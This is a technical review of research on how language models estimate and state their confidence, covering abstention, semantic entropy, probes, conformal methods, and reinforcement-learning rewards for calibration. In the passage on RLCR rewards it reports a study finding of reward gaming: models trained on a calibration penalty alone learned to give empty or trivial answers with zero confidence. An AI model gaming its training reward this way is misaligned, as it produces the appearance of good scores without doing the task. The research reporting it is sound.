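*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to answer questions that can't be answered as asked, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on its weight and the question omits the weight. The paper compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. The extra training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. With a larger reasoning budget, one of the reasoning models, s1.1, got more answerable questions right, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.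 Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain. Part of the problem may therefore be how models turn doubt into a final answer. Consistent with this, a system prompt that described when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often.

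### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in what they compared and how they measured doubt:

| Study | Comparison | Questions | Measure of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Reasoning and ordinary models | Trivia and multiple choice | Ten confidence levels |
| Zeng and colleagues | Reasoning and ordinary models | Mathematics, science and hard factual questions | Percentage |
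| Mei and colleagues | Two reasoning models at three effort levels | Mostly multiple choice, plus hard factual questions | Percentage |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | One ordinary model with four prompts | 47 trap questions | Number from 0 to 1 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Reasoning and ordinary models, and different budgets | Unanswerable questions | Whether the model abstains |

Yoon and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its reasoning counterpart, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which makes it possible to hold the models constant. Each cell gives the ordinary model's result first:

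| Questions | Confidence format | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | Percentage | 9.7% → 65.7% | 0.752 → 0.240 | 0.695 → 0.813 |
| TriviaQA | Ten levels | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| NonambigQA | Ten levels | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| NonambigQA | Number from 0 to 1 | 52.4% → 47.7% | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
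| SimpleQA | Percentage | 5.3% → 7.3% | 0.623 → 0.702 | 0.615 → 0.611 |

In mathematics, most of the improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy. Accuracy rose by 56 points and expected calibration error fell by 51, so average confidence probably changed little.

On the trivia questions, accuracy barely changed, and the reasoning model did better on the ten-level scale because it was less confident. This benefit depends on the format. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a number instead, the reasoning model's ECE on NonambigQA was no better than the ordinary model's, and the same was true of two of the other three pairs.

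Reasoning raised confidence on the hard factual questions in SimpleQA. Part of the ECE difference there comes from selection, because Zeng and colleagues left out unanswered questions and the ordinary model skipped far more questions. On the questions both models attempted, their accuracy was almost identical (17.4% and 17.5%), but the reasoning model's ECE was still higher (0.640 against 0.591), so it was about 5 percentage points more confident without being more accurate.

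Reasoning improved discrimination (AUROC) in four of the five rows, but it doesn't always help on factual questions. When Yoon and colleagues ran the reasoning model with its recommended random sampling, its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.767, about the same as the ordinary model's 0.769. *Calibration Is Not Enough* also found very similar results for ordinary and reasoning models on three sets of short factual questions, including TriviaQA.

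The two models also differ in training. R1-Distill-Qwen started from the base model, so it may have missed training that taught the chat model to decline questions. That difference can't explain the drop in abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found, because their reasoning models started from chat models.

### Varying effort within recent models

Changing the effort setting of a single model avoids these differences in training. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, did this with four models from late 2025. The models forecast quantities such as the year's shortfall in the silver supply, and for each one they gave a range that should contain the outcome 90% of the time. The table shows how often it did:

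| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |

More effort made three of the four models less overconfident, though all of them stayed well short of 90%. Wider ranges alone could raise these percentages, so the researchers also used a proper scoring rule that penalizes both wide ranges and misses. That score improved with effort for the same three models, but GPT-5.1 scored best at medium effort.

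Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found no improvement in reliability from longer reasoning. They asked nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to estimate population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Higher reasoning effort widened the ranges, but across all the models they did not contain the true value significantly more often.

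This comparison is less certain because the models did not answer the same questions at every level of effort. Gemini 3 Pro gave no valid answer to 21.5% of the questions at low effort but answered all of them at high effort, and the unanswered questions were probably harder. The effect of longer reasoning may also depend on the kind of question, since a model can reason about trends and causes when making a forecast but relies more on what it already knows when estimating a survey statistic.

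## How can uncertainty be measured without asking the model?

Researchers can estimate a model's uncertainty from how much its answers vary or from its internal activity, without relying on its stated confidence. Conformal methods turn such an estimate into a rule that limits how often the model gives wrong answers. The methods differ in how much computation and access to the model they need, and in which errors they miss.

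### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculate the spread of a model's answers over different meanings in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten, and took one more answer with the randomness turned almost off. The method tries to predict whether that extra answer is right.
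2. Group the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as judged by a second language model. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.
3. Calculate the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each group and the sum runs over all groups.

The standard version calculates p from the token probabilities of the answers in each group. A discrete version uses each group's share of the answers instead, so it needs only the text, and performed about as well.

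Suppose a model answers a question about a scientist's birthplace ten times. Six answers name Lyon, three name Dijon and one names Nantes. The entropy is

0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.898

or about 0.90 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. Ten matching answers would give 0, and ten different ones 2.30. If the four minority answers had each named a different city, the entropy would rise to 1.23, although Lyon's share would still be 60%.

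Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy without grouping by meaning reached 0.691, and a version of Kadavath and colleagues' self-evaluation method reached 0.698.

### What semantic entropy misses

Like simple agreement, semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. If all ten answers state the same misconception, they form a single group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. The entropy is also 0 for a fact that the model always gets right. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method only for what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. It isn't meant to detect systematic failures of reasoning or misconceptions learned from training text.

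Ten samples can also miss variation. If a model gives a different answer one time in ten, all ten samples will agree 35% of the time.

Grouping by meaning can go wrong too. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

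Most of the extra computation goes into generating ten more answers. If all ten differ, grouping them takes up to 90 checks of whether one answer implies another. Longer texts need more computation because they contain many claims. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into separate claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times.

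### How much do more samples help reasoning models?

Sampling is especially compute-intensive for reasoning models, because every sample includes a full chain of thought. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tests how many samples are worth drawing, using three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and 17 sets of mostly multiple-choice questions.

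They didn't test semantic entropy, but grouping by meaning matters little when answers are letters or numbers. They compared agreement with the average confidence stated in the samples that gave the most common answer, and tried an equal mix of the two measures. These are the average AUROCs:

| Measure | Samples | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
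| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

With two samples, agreement can only be 50% or 100%, which gives many right and wrong answers the same score. Agreement as a measure improved steadily with more samples but still performed worse on average than stated confidence. With eight samples, it performed better on only four of the 17 sets: competition mathematics, physics, engineering and law.

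Combining stated confidence with agreement between samples worked better with two samples than either measure alone did with eight. Stated confidence therefore contains information that agreement lacks, and collecting it from samples the researcher is already generating takes almost no extra compute.

Agreement also became less informative when one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, reasoned for longer, even with the same total number of tokens. Del and colleagues suggest that during a long chain of thought, the model may already consider and reject alternatives that would otherwise show up as disagreement between samples.

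### Training a probe

A probe tries to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer will be right. At each token, every layer of the model produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use a simple kind of probe:

1. Give the model questions with known answers, and record the activations of one layer at the last token of each question, before the model starts to answer.
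2. Let the model answer, and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Average the activations for the questions it got right, and separately for those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages is a direction, w.
4. For a new question with activations h, calculate (h − m) · w / |w|, where m is the midpoint between the two averages. A higher score predicts a right answer.

Suppose a model has only two activations, which average (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5 and m is (2.5, 1). For a new question with activations (3, 2), the score is (0.5 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 1.1. The score is positive, so the question looks more like those the model got right. The score can be used to rank questions, but it isn't a probability.

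A probe needs labeled questions for training, but about 2,560 were enough to match the results from 48,540. Once trained, it takes almost no compute to run, and it gives a prediction before the model starts writing.

### Do probes work on new subjects?

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on trivia questions for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested them on other subjects. For comparison, they trained classifiers that saw only a numerical representation of the question's text and nothing of the model's activity. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models:

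| Test questions | Probe | Question text only |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the question's text was usually at least as informative as the model's activations, so a probe that does well on familiar questions may only be detecting which ones are hard. Probes did better than the text on most other subjects, which suggests that they also detect something about the model itself.

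On GSM8K, the trivia probes were little better than chance. Probes generally did reasonably well on new questions from the set they were trained on, so the problem on GSM8K seems to be transfer. Yona and colleagues cite the poor transfer of probes as evidence that models may lack the information to separate truths from errors. Models may instead have the information but represent it in a different direction for each kind of task. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe trained on programming tasks reached an AUROC of 0.881 on held-out tasks, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

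How well a probe works also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with four classifiers that saw only features of the question, such as its words, subject and year. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's accuracy in predicting correctness was at most about 3 percentage points higher than the best classifier's, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, it was 21 to 25 points higher on two sets of trivia questions.

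Llama's probe also kept most of its advantage on new question sets, while the Qwen and Gemma 2 2B probes lost theirs. This may be because part of Llama 3's post-training taught the model to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently and wrongly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar.

Even a good probe may add little to what the output already shows. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested how much a model's activations improved error prediction on cybersecurity questions, compared with using everything else, including the question, the response, token probabilities and agreement among samples. Adding activations raised the AUROC by about 0.004 when the models had to recall the identifiers of attack techniques and software weaknesses, and by 0.039 for Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions. The recall task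 left little room for improvement, because for one of the two models the identifier alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.98.

### The "can't answer" circuit

A probe can predict errors without explaining how the model decides whether to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of that process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It identifies features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traces how some strengthen or suppress others.

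"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active for any question and pushes the model to say that it doesn't have enough information. When a question mentions someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress the default and the model answers. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't activate those features strongly enough, so the model declines to say which sport he plays.

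The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features directly. When they turned on the "known answer" features, the model said that Michael Batkin plays chess.

The same thing can happen without interference when a model recognizes a name but doesn't know the relevant fact. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a plausible title, that of a famous paper he didn't write. His name had partly activated the "known entity" features, which suppressed the default refusal. The switch responds to whether the subject is familiar, not to whether the model has the answer, so a detector that read only these features would miss such errors.

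Kazei found that pushing Qwen3-1.7B's activations away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers but didn't change the answers that were already right. Whether the model attempts an answer therefore seems partly separate from what it knows.

Tracing a circuit is not yet a practical way to check individual answers. Anthropic reported that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work.

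### Conformal methods

Conformal methods turn any measure of confidence into a rule with a guaranteed error rate. They need a calibration set, which is a collection of questions with known answers. Suppose a developer has 99 such questions and wants the model to answer wrongly on at most 5% of new ones, abstaining when it is too unsure:

1. The model answers all 99 questions. The developer records its confidence in each wrong answer, and a zero for each right one.
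2. The developer sorts these 99 numbers and takes the 95th smallest as the threshold. At most four wrong answers have a confidence above it.
3. The model answers a new question only if its confidence is above the threshold.

If the new question comes from the same source, its number is equally likely to be at any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. The model makes an error only if the number is in the top five, so the chance of an error is at most 5%. For n calibration questions and a maximum error rate of α, the threshold is the number at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

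*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a more common version, which returns a set of possible answers. The developer chooses how often the set must contain the right answer, for example 90% of the time. When the model is unsure, the set gets larger.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence measure is poor, although the model then has to abstain more often or return larger sets. But it covers less than it may seem to:

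- It limits errors as a share of all questions, including those the model skips. If the model answers 20 of 100 questions and gets five wrong, it meets the 5% limit even though a quarter of its answers are wrong.
- It applies to the average question. The error rate could be 2% on three quarters of the questions and 14% on the rest.
- It also averages over possible calibration sets. With only 99 questions, an unlucky set could easily produce a threshold with a true error rate of 7%.

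The guarantee also requires the calibration questions and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. If the threshold was set on trivia, the guarantee doesn't carry over to medical questions. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, its sets contained the right answer more reliably than the standard method's when the calibration and test questions came from different subjects.

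The guarantee can fail even if the questions stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, models saw other models' answers before giving their own. When those answers were unanimously wrong, the share of sets containing the right answer fell from 90% to 74% overall, and from 87% to 47% on questions where the model had low confidence. A developer who monitored only the overall average would have missed the larger drop.

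### Comparing the methods on high-stakes questions

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, compared methods on 347,496 responses from six open reasoning models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. The questions covered medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning. The researchers trained the methods on ten sets of questions and tested them on six others. They presented the benchmark at EACL, a conference on computational linguistics, in March 2026. These are some of the average results:

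| Method | What it uses | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| Simple probe (PHSV) | Activations at separate reasoning steps | 0.598 | 0.197 |
| Token statistics (TLCC) | Token probabilities over the whole response | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| Sequence model (SFHS-Conv) | Activations from all steps in order | 0.653 | 0.165 |
| Graph model (GNN-SB-GraphSAGE) | Activations from all steps, linked together | 0.659 | 0.154 |
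| Text classifier (ETTIN) | Text of the reasoning | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| Text classifier with step structure (ETTIN-HGA) | Text of the reasoning, divided into steps | 0.670 | 0.148 |

None of the methods worked well. Even the best had an AUROC of only 0.672, which means it ranked a wrong answer above a right one about a third of the time. Nearly all were badly calibrated on MedMCQA, one of the medical sets. Methods that used activations did no better than a classifier that used only the text.

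Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that discrimination and calibration persistently trade off, because no method ranked first on both. Their results give little support for this. The text classifier with step structure had the best ECE, and its AUROC was only 0.002 below the highest, a small gap given that results typically varied by about 0.03 from one model to another.

The benchmark leaves out sampling, which the researchers thought would take too much compute for long responses. Del and colleagues found higher AUROCs for sampling, but these aren't directly comparable with the benchmark's results because their questions or models were probably easier to judge. Stated confidence from a single response also scored much higher in their tests (0.685 to 0.738) than in the benchmark (0.603). Khanmohammadi and colleagues also limited responses to 4,096 tokens, which may have cut some reasoning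 short.

### Which methods can users of commercial models apply?

Li and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model: its text alone, its text and token probabilities, and its activations. Probes and circuit tracing require activations, which outsiders can normally get only from models whose weights are public, so usually only the developer can use these methods on a commercial model.

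Access to token probabilities varies by provider and can change. Farquhar and colleagues developed the discrete version of semantic entropy because GPT-4 didn't provide these probabilities when they ran their experiments, although it did by the time they published.

Users who can see only a model's text can sample several answers to the same question, calculate discrete semantic entropy, and combine the agreement among answers with the model's stated confidence. If they have a few hundred questions with known answers, they can also set a conformal threshold on any of these measures. A text classifier like ETTIN also works without access to activations, but only if the provider shows the model's reasoning.

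## Can a model be trained to state its confidence without losing accuracy?

Training can make a small model's stated confidence much better calibrated with little or no loss of accuracy. How much accuracy is lost seems to depend on how training combines the reward for a right answer with the reward for accurate confidence. The best-known method adds the two rewards together. Its inventors found almost no loss of accuracy, but four other teams measured losses, some large.

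### One reward for the answer and the confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, answers it and then states a confidence c between 0 and 1. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

z − (c − z)²

The first term is the usual RLVR reward, and the second is the Brier penalty. Suppose the answer has probability p of being right. The first term is then worth p on average, and the average Brier penalty is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The expected reward is therefore

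p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero only when c equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average score is then p², which rises with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance, stating those chances gives average scores of 0.36 and 0.09.

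The Brier penalty alone would favor wrong answers. A model that states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time incurs an average penalty of 0.24, while a model that writes nonsense and states zero confidence incurs none. Adding a reward for correctness removes this incentive. If a model has probability p of being right, switching to nonsense saves an average of p(1 − p) in penalties but loses an average of p in reward, which is always larger. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, resulting in perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

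### Why a logarithmic score can reward wrong answers

The logarithmic score is also proper, but it doesn't work in the same formula. With an honest confidence, the expected reward would be

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.2 this is 0.2 − 0.32 − 0.18, or about −0.30. The model would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and state zero confidence, which earns 0. An honest attempt earns more than 0 only when its chance of success is above about 65%. Increasing the reward for right answers lowers that threshold but never removes it, because the logarithmic penalty always outweighs the reward for answers that are very unlikely to be right.

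Damani and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule can reward calibrated confidence without discouraging accuracy if its penalties are bounded and the reward for a right answer is large enough. With the Brier penalty, the minimum reward is one point. If a right answer earned only half a point, any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right would score lower on average than one certain to be wrong.

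The researchers tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next draw, or could answer −1 with zero confidence. When trained with the logarithmic score, it answered −1 almost every time and got nothing right. When trained with the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. The logarithmic score did much less harm to accuracy on ordinary questions. On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, the model trained with it reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. The researchers suggest that the collapse depends on the data and the size of the model.

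### What RLCR achieved

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. HotpotQA questions require facts from two paragraphs, which the model has to find among irrelevant ones. In two thirds of the training questions, the researchers removed one or both of these two paragraphs, so that the model would often lack the facts it needed.

RLCR raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7% to 62.1%, close to the 63.0% reached with plain RLVR. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 after RLCR and 0.37 after RLVR. RLCR's stated confidence also distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better, with an AUROC of 0.69, while RLVR's was no better than chance at 0.50. On mathematics problems, RLCR had an accuracy of 72.7% and an ECE of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for RLVR.

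RLCR was also less accurate than RLVR on HotpotQA by 0.4 points with OLMo-2-7B and 0.9 points with Qwen3-8B. All four differences are small enough to be noise, though RLCR was less accurate in every case.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from the analysis of possible errors that RLCR models write before they state their confidence. Telling the RLVR model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE to 0.09 and cut its responses from 249 tokens to 113.

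A developer could instead train a second model to judge the RLVR model's answers. This can't reduce accuracy, because the RLVR model doesn't change. On mathematics, the judge separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67), but this approach requires training and running two large models. RLCR matched the judge when its model was first trained on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis.

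Stated confidence can also improve a model's accuracy. When the researchers sampled several answers to a question and took a vote, weighting each vote by its stated confidence picked the correct answer more often than a simple majority did.

### Rewarding only the confidence

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, found a safe way to use the logarithmic score. The model answers first, and the answer then becomes a fixed part of the prompt. Training rewards only the number the model states next, from 0 to 10, so the model can't improve its score by choosing a worse answer. (The researchers clip the extremes, because the logarithm of zero is infinite.)

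After Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on questions from TriviaQA, its ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859. The training could also have changed its accuracy, because the same weights produce both the answers and the confidence, but accuracy was 63.1% before and after. In four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points.

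A model can therefore learn to state its confidence without losing accuracy. The experiment doesn't test whether a model can learn to state its confidence and improve its answers at the same time, because the training didn't reward better answers.

### The dispute over accuracy

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and with their own method, DCPO. Over five sets of mathematics problems, accuracy averaged 56.5% with RLCR, 60.8% with DCPO and 60.4% with plain RLVR.

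Part of RLVR's lead over RLCR comes from the prompt. When the researchers asked the RLVR model to state its confidence with each answer, which it had never done in training, its accuracy fell to 57.4%, only 0.9 points above RLCR. The prompt can't explain the gap between RLCR and DCPO, since both were trained with the prompt that asks for confidence.

The gap is also concentrated in a few hard problems. RLCR and DCPO both scored 90.2% on MATH-500, the easiest of the five sets. Two sets from the AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year, account for 2.6 of the 4.3 points. On the 2024 set, RLCR scored 8.8 points lower than DCPO, a difference of fewer than three problems.

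The two teams' experiments differ in several ways:

- Damani and colleagues started from a base model, while Ma and colleagues started from one that had already gone through post-training.
- The first team tested mathematics on MATH-500, school problems and a held-out part of the training set. The second used mostly competition problems.
- The first team sampled 32 responses to each of 15,000 mathematics problems, or 480,000 in all. The second sampled 8 responses per problem for about 120 steps with a batch size of 256, which makes about 246,000 if the batch size counts problems.
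- The first team removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the step that Bereket and Leskovec found can push predictions to extremes. The second team's formulas include it.

Less training could matter because a model learning both to answer questions and to state its confidence may need longer to reach the same accuracy. Neither team trained until accuracy stopped rising, so we don't know whether RLCR would have caught up.

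### Why hard questions may suffer most

RLCR's reward formula may explain the losses on hard problems. A right answer with confidence c earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c², a difference of 2c. Being right instead of wrong therefore adds 1.8 points at 90% confidence, 0.2 at 10%, and nothing at zero. Under plain RLVR, it always adds 1 point.

If a model has learned to state zero confidence on problems it nearly always fails, it gets the same reward for solving one as for failing, so training doesn't reinforce the solution. The best policy is still to answer well and state the true chance of being correct, as the derivation showed, but training may be slow to reach it. Dividing by the standard deviation restores the training signal when all the responses in a group state the same low but nonzero confidence, but not when they all state zero. Ma and colleagues report that stated confidences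 did collapse toward extreme values under RLCR.

Results from Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, fit this account. They trained three models on mathematics problems with each method. RLCR scored 7.4 points below RLVR for the model that was least accurate before training (33%), 2.0 points below for the next (41%) and 0.6 points below for the best (56%). The programming results of Ma and colleagues show the same pattern. RLCR scored 5.3 points below RLVR on a version of LiveCodeBench where RLVR solved 32% of the problems, and 1.3 points below on an easier set where RLVR solved 94%.

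Other results don't fit. OLMo-2-7B got only 16.4% of HotpotQA questions right before training, yet it lost just 0.4 points with RLCR. *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, a later paper from the group behind RLCR, reports mixed results. Qwen3-8B's first-choice accuracy was 5 points higher with RLCR than with RLVR on medical diagnosis, but 2 points lower on both HotpotQA and programming. The paper also extends RLCR so that the model gives several answers, each with its own confidence, for example tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%.

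### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

DCPO, the method of Ma and colleagues, splits each response at a marker, with the reasoning and answer before it and the confidence after it. Each part has its own reward and advantage, and training applies each advantage only to the tokens in its part. A poorly calibrated confidence therefore can't directly lower the probability of a good solution, which was the problem behind the gradient conflict.

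A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, as usual. The reward for the stated confidence depends on how close that confidence is to a target halfway between the response's own result and the success rate of the whole group. If two of eight attempts are right, the success rate is 25%, so the target is 0.625 for the right attempts and 0.125 for the wrong ones. The success rate is a steadier signal than a single result, but including the single result rewards the model for being surer of some answers than others.

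DCPO had an average ECE of 0.128 over the five mathematics sets, compared with 0.139 for RLCR, 0.372 for plain RLVR and 0.435 for the untrained model. DCPO and RLCR were close on ECE, so DCPO's main advantage over RLCR was in accuracy. On Qwen3-14B, the two methods again had similar ECEs, and DCPO was more accurate on all five sets.

The best evidence that separation matters comes from removing it. When the researchers kept DCPO's other parts but stopped separating the two objectives, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.258. The training target mattered as well:

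| Target for the confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Half own result, half group success rate | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Own result only | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| Group success rate only | 60.5% | 0.209 |

The target affects only the confidence tokens, so the drop to 58.7% must have come from chance or through the weights that produce both the answer and the confidence. Because the two skills share those weights, separate rewards don't make them fully independent.

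DCPO's confidence reward also has a theoretical flaw. The paper proves that under a proper scoring rule, the best confidence to state is the success rate, but the method uses the absolute distance from the target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. In the example, the target is 12.5% for three out of four attempts. If the model can't tell which of its attempts are right, it minimizes the average distance by always stating 12.5%, half its true chance of being right. With six of eight attempts right, it would do best by stating 87.5% when its true chance is 75%. Using the squared distance instead would remove this bias.

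### Replacing the teacher's confidence

CaOPD applies the same separation to self-distillation, where the student can pick up certainty from a teacher that has extra information about the solution. Zhang and colleagues let the student attempt each question several times without the extra information and measure its success rate. They then replace the confidence in both the student's response and the teacher's prompt with that rate. The rest of the training stays the same, so the student still learns the teacher's reasoning.

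Eight attempts per question were enough. One of the two distillation methods, SDPO, already generates these attempts, so calculating the success rate takes almost no extra computation. The other, SDFT, needs additional sampling.

Adding CaOPD left accuracy almost unchanged or improved it in all eight comparisons. The table shows accuracy, with the ECE in parentheses:

| Model and task | SDFT | SDFT with CaOPD | SDPO | SDPO with CaOPD |
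|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 49.1% (0.486) | 50.0% (0.266) | 80.6% (0.157) | 80.3% (0.141) |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 67.6% (0.321) | 70.6% (0.228) | 66.2% (0.298) | 70.9% (0.133) |
| Olmo-3-7B, science questions | 45.2% (0.429) | 44.8% (0.176) | 63.0% (0.286) | 64.0% (0.241) |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 67.6% (0.304) | 72.1% (0.177) | 68.0% (0.314) | 67.6% (0.180) |

Models trained with CaOPD can still be underconfident or overconfident. After SDFT with CaOPD, Qwen3-8B was underconfident on science questions by 12 points on average. After SDPO with CaOPD, Olmo-3-7B was still overconfident on them by 23 points.

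CaOPD also gives every answer to a question the same target, right or wrong. This can teach a model which questions are hard for it, but it doesn't train the model to state lower confidence in a wrong answer than in a right answer to the same question. The target is like the score in *Calibration Is Not Enough* that looked informative only because it followed question difficulty.

To see whether size alone would fix overconfidence, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. With SDFT, average stated confidence stayed near 100% at every size, even though larger models were right more often. Stated confidence rose along with accuracy when the models were trained with CaOPD. They report that an 8-billion-parameter model trained with CaOPD had calibration close to that of leading commercial models, but the comparison favors the small model because it had trained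 on the same kind of questions.

### Reading the confidence from token probabilities

RLCR, *Rewarding Doubt* and DCPO all have the model write its confidence as a number, which it samples like any other text. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that this wastes information. If a model is equally likely to write 0.5 or 0.9, its average squared error is 0.04 higher than if it always wrote the average, 0.7. Models also tend to reuse the same few numbers.

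Part of this problem can be fixed without retraining, by replacing the confidence each model stated with the average of the values it might have stated, weighted by their probabilities. This raised the AUROC of a plain RLVR model on mathematics from 0.775 to 0.864. Its ECE hardly changed (0.199 to 0.192), since averaging can't correct a general tendency to state high confidence.

Their own method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, for the confidence. After the answer, the program reads the probability of each as the next token and calculates

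c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

If H has a probability of 0.03 and L has 0.01, the confidence c is 75%. Because c is a smooth function of the model's weights, training can calculate exactly how to change them to bring c closer to a target. Training a written number instead requires sampling different numbers and comparing their rewards. CREDO uses the same kind of target as DCPO but penalizes the squared distance from it, so it avoids the bias described above.

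CREDO also uses the confidence to improve the answers. It gives more weight to responses with surprising results, such as a confident error or an unexpected success. Qwen3-8B trained with this weighting reached 75.3% accuracy in mathematics and 61.1% in programming. Without it, accuracy fell to 72.1% and 57.2%, close to DCPO's results. The accuracy gain therefore depends on how CREDO uses the confidence as well as how it measures it, though these comparisons rest on one training run each.

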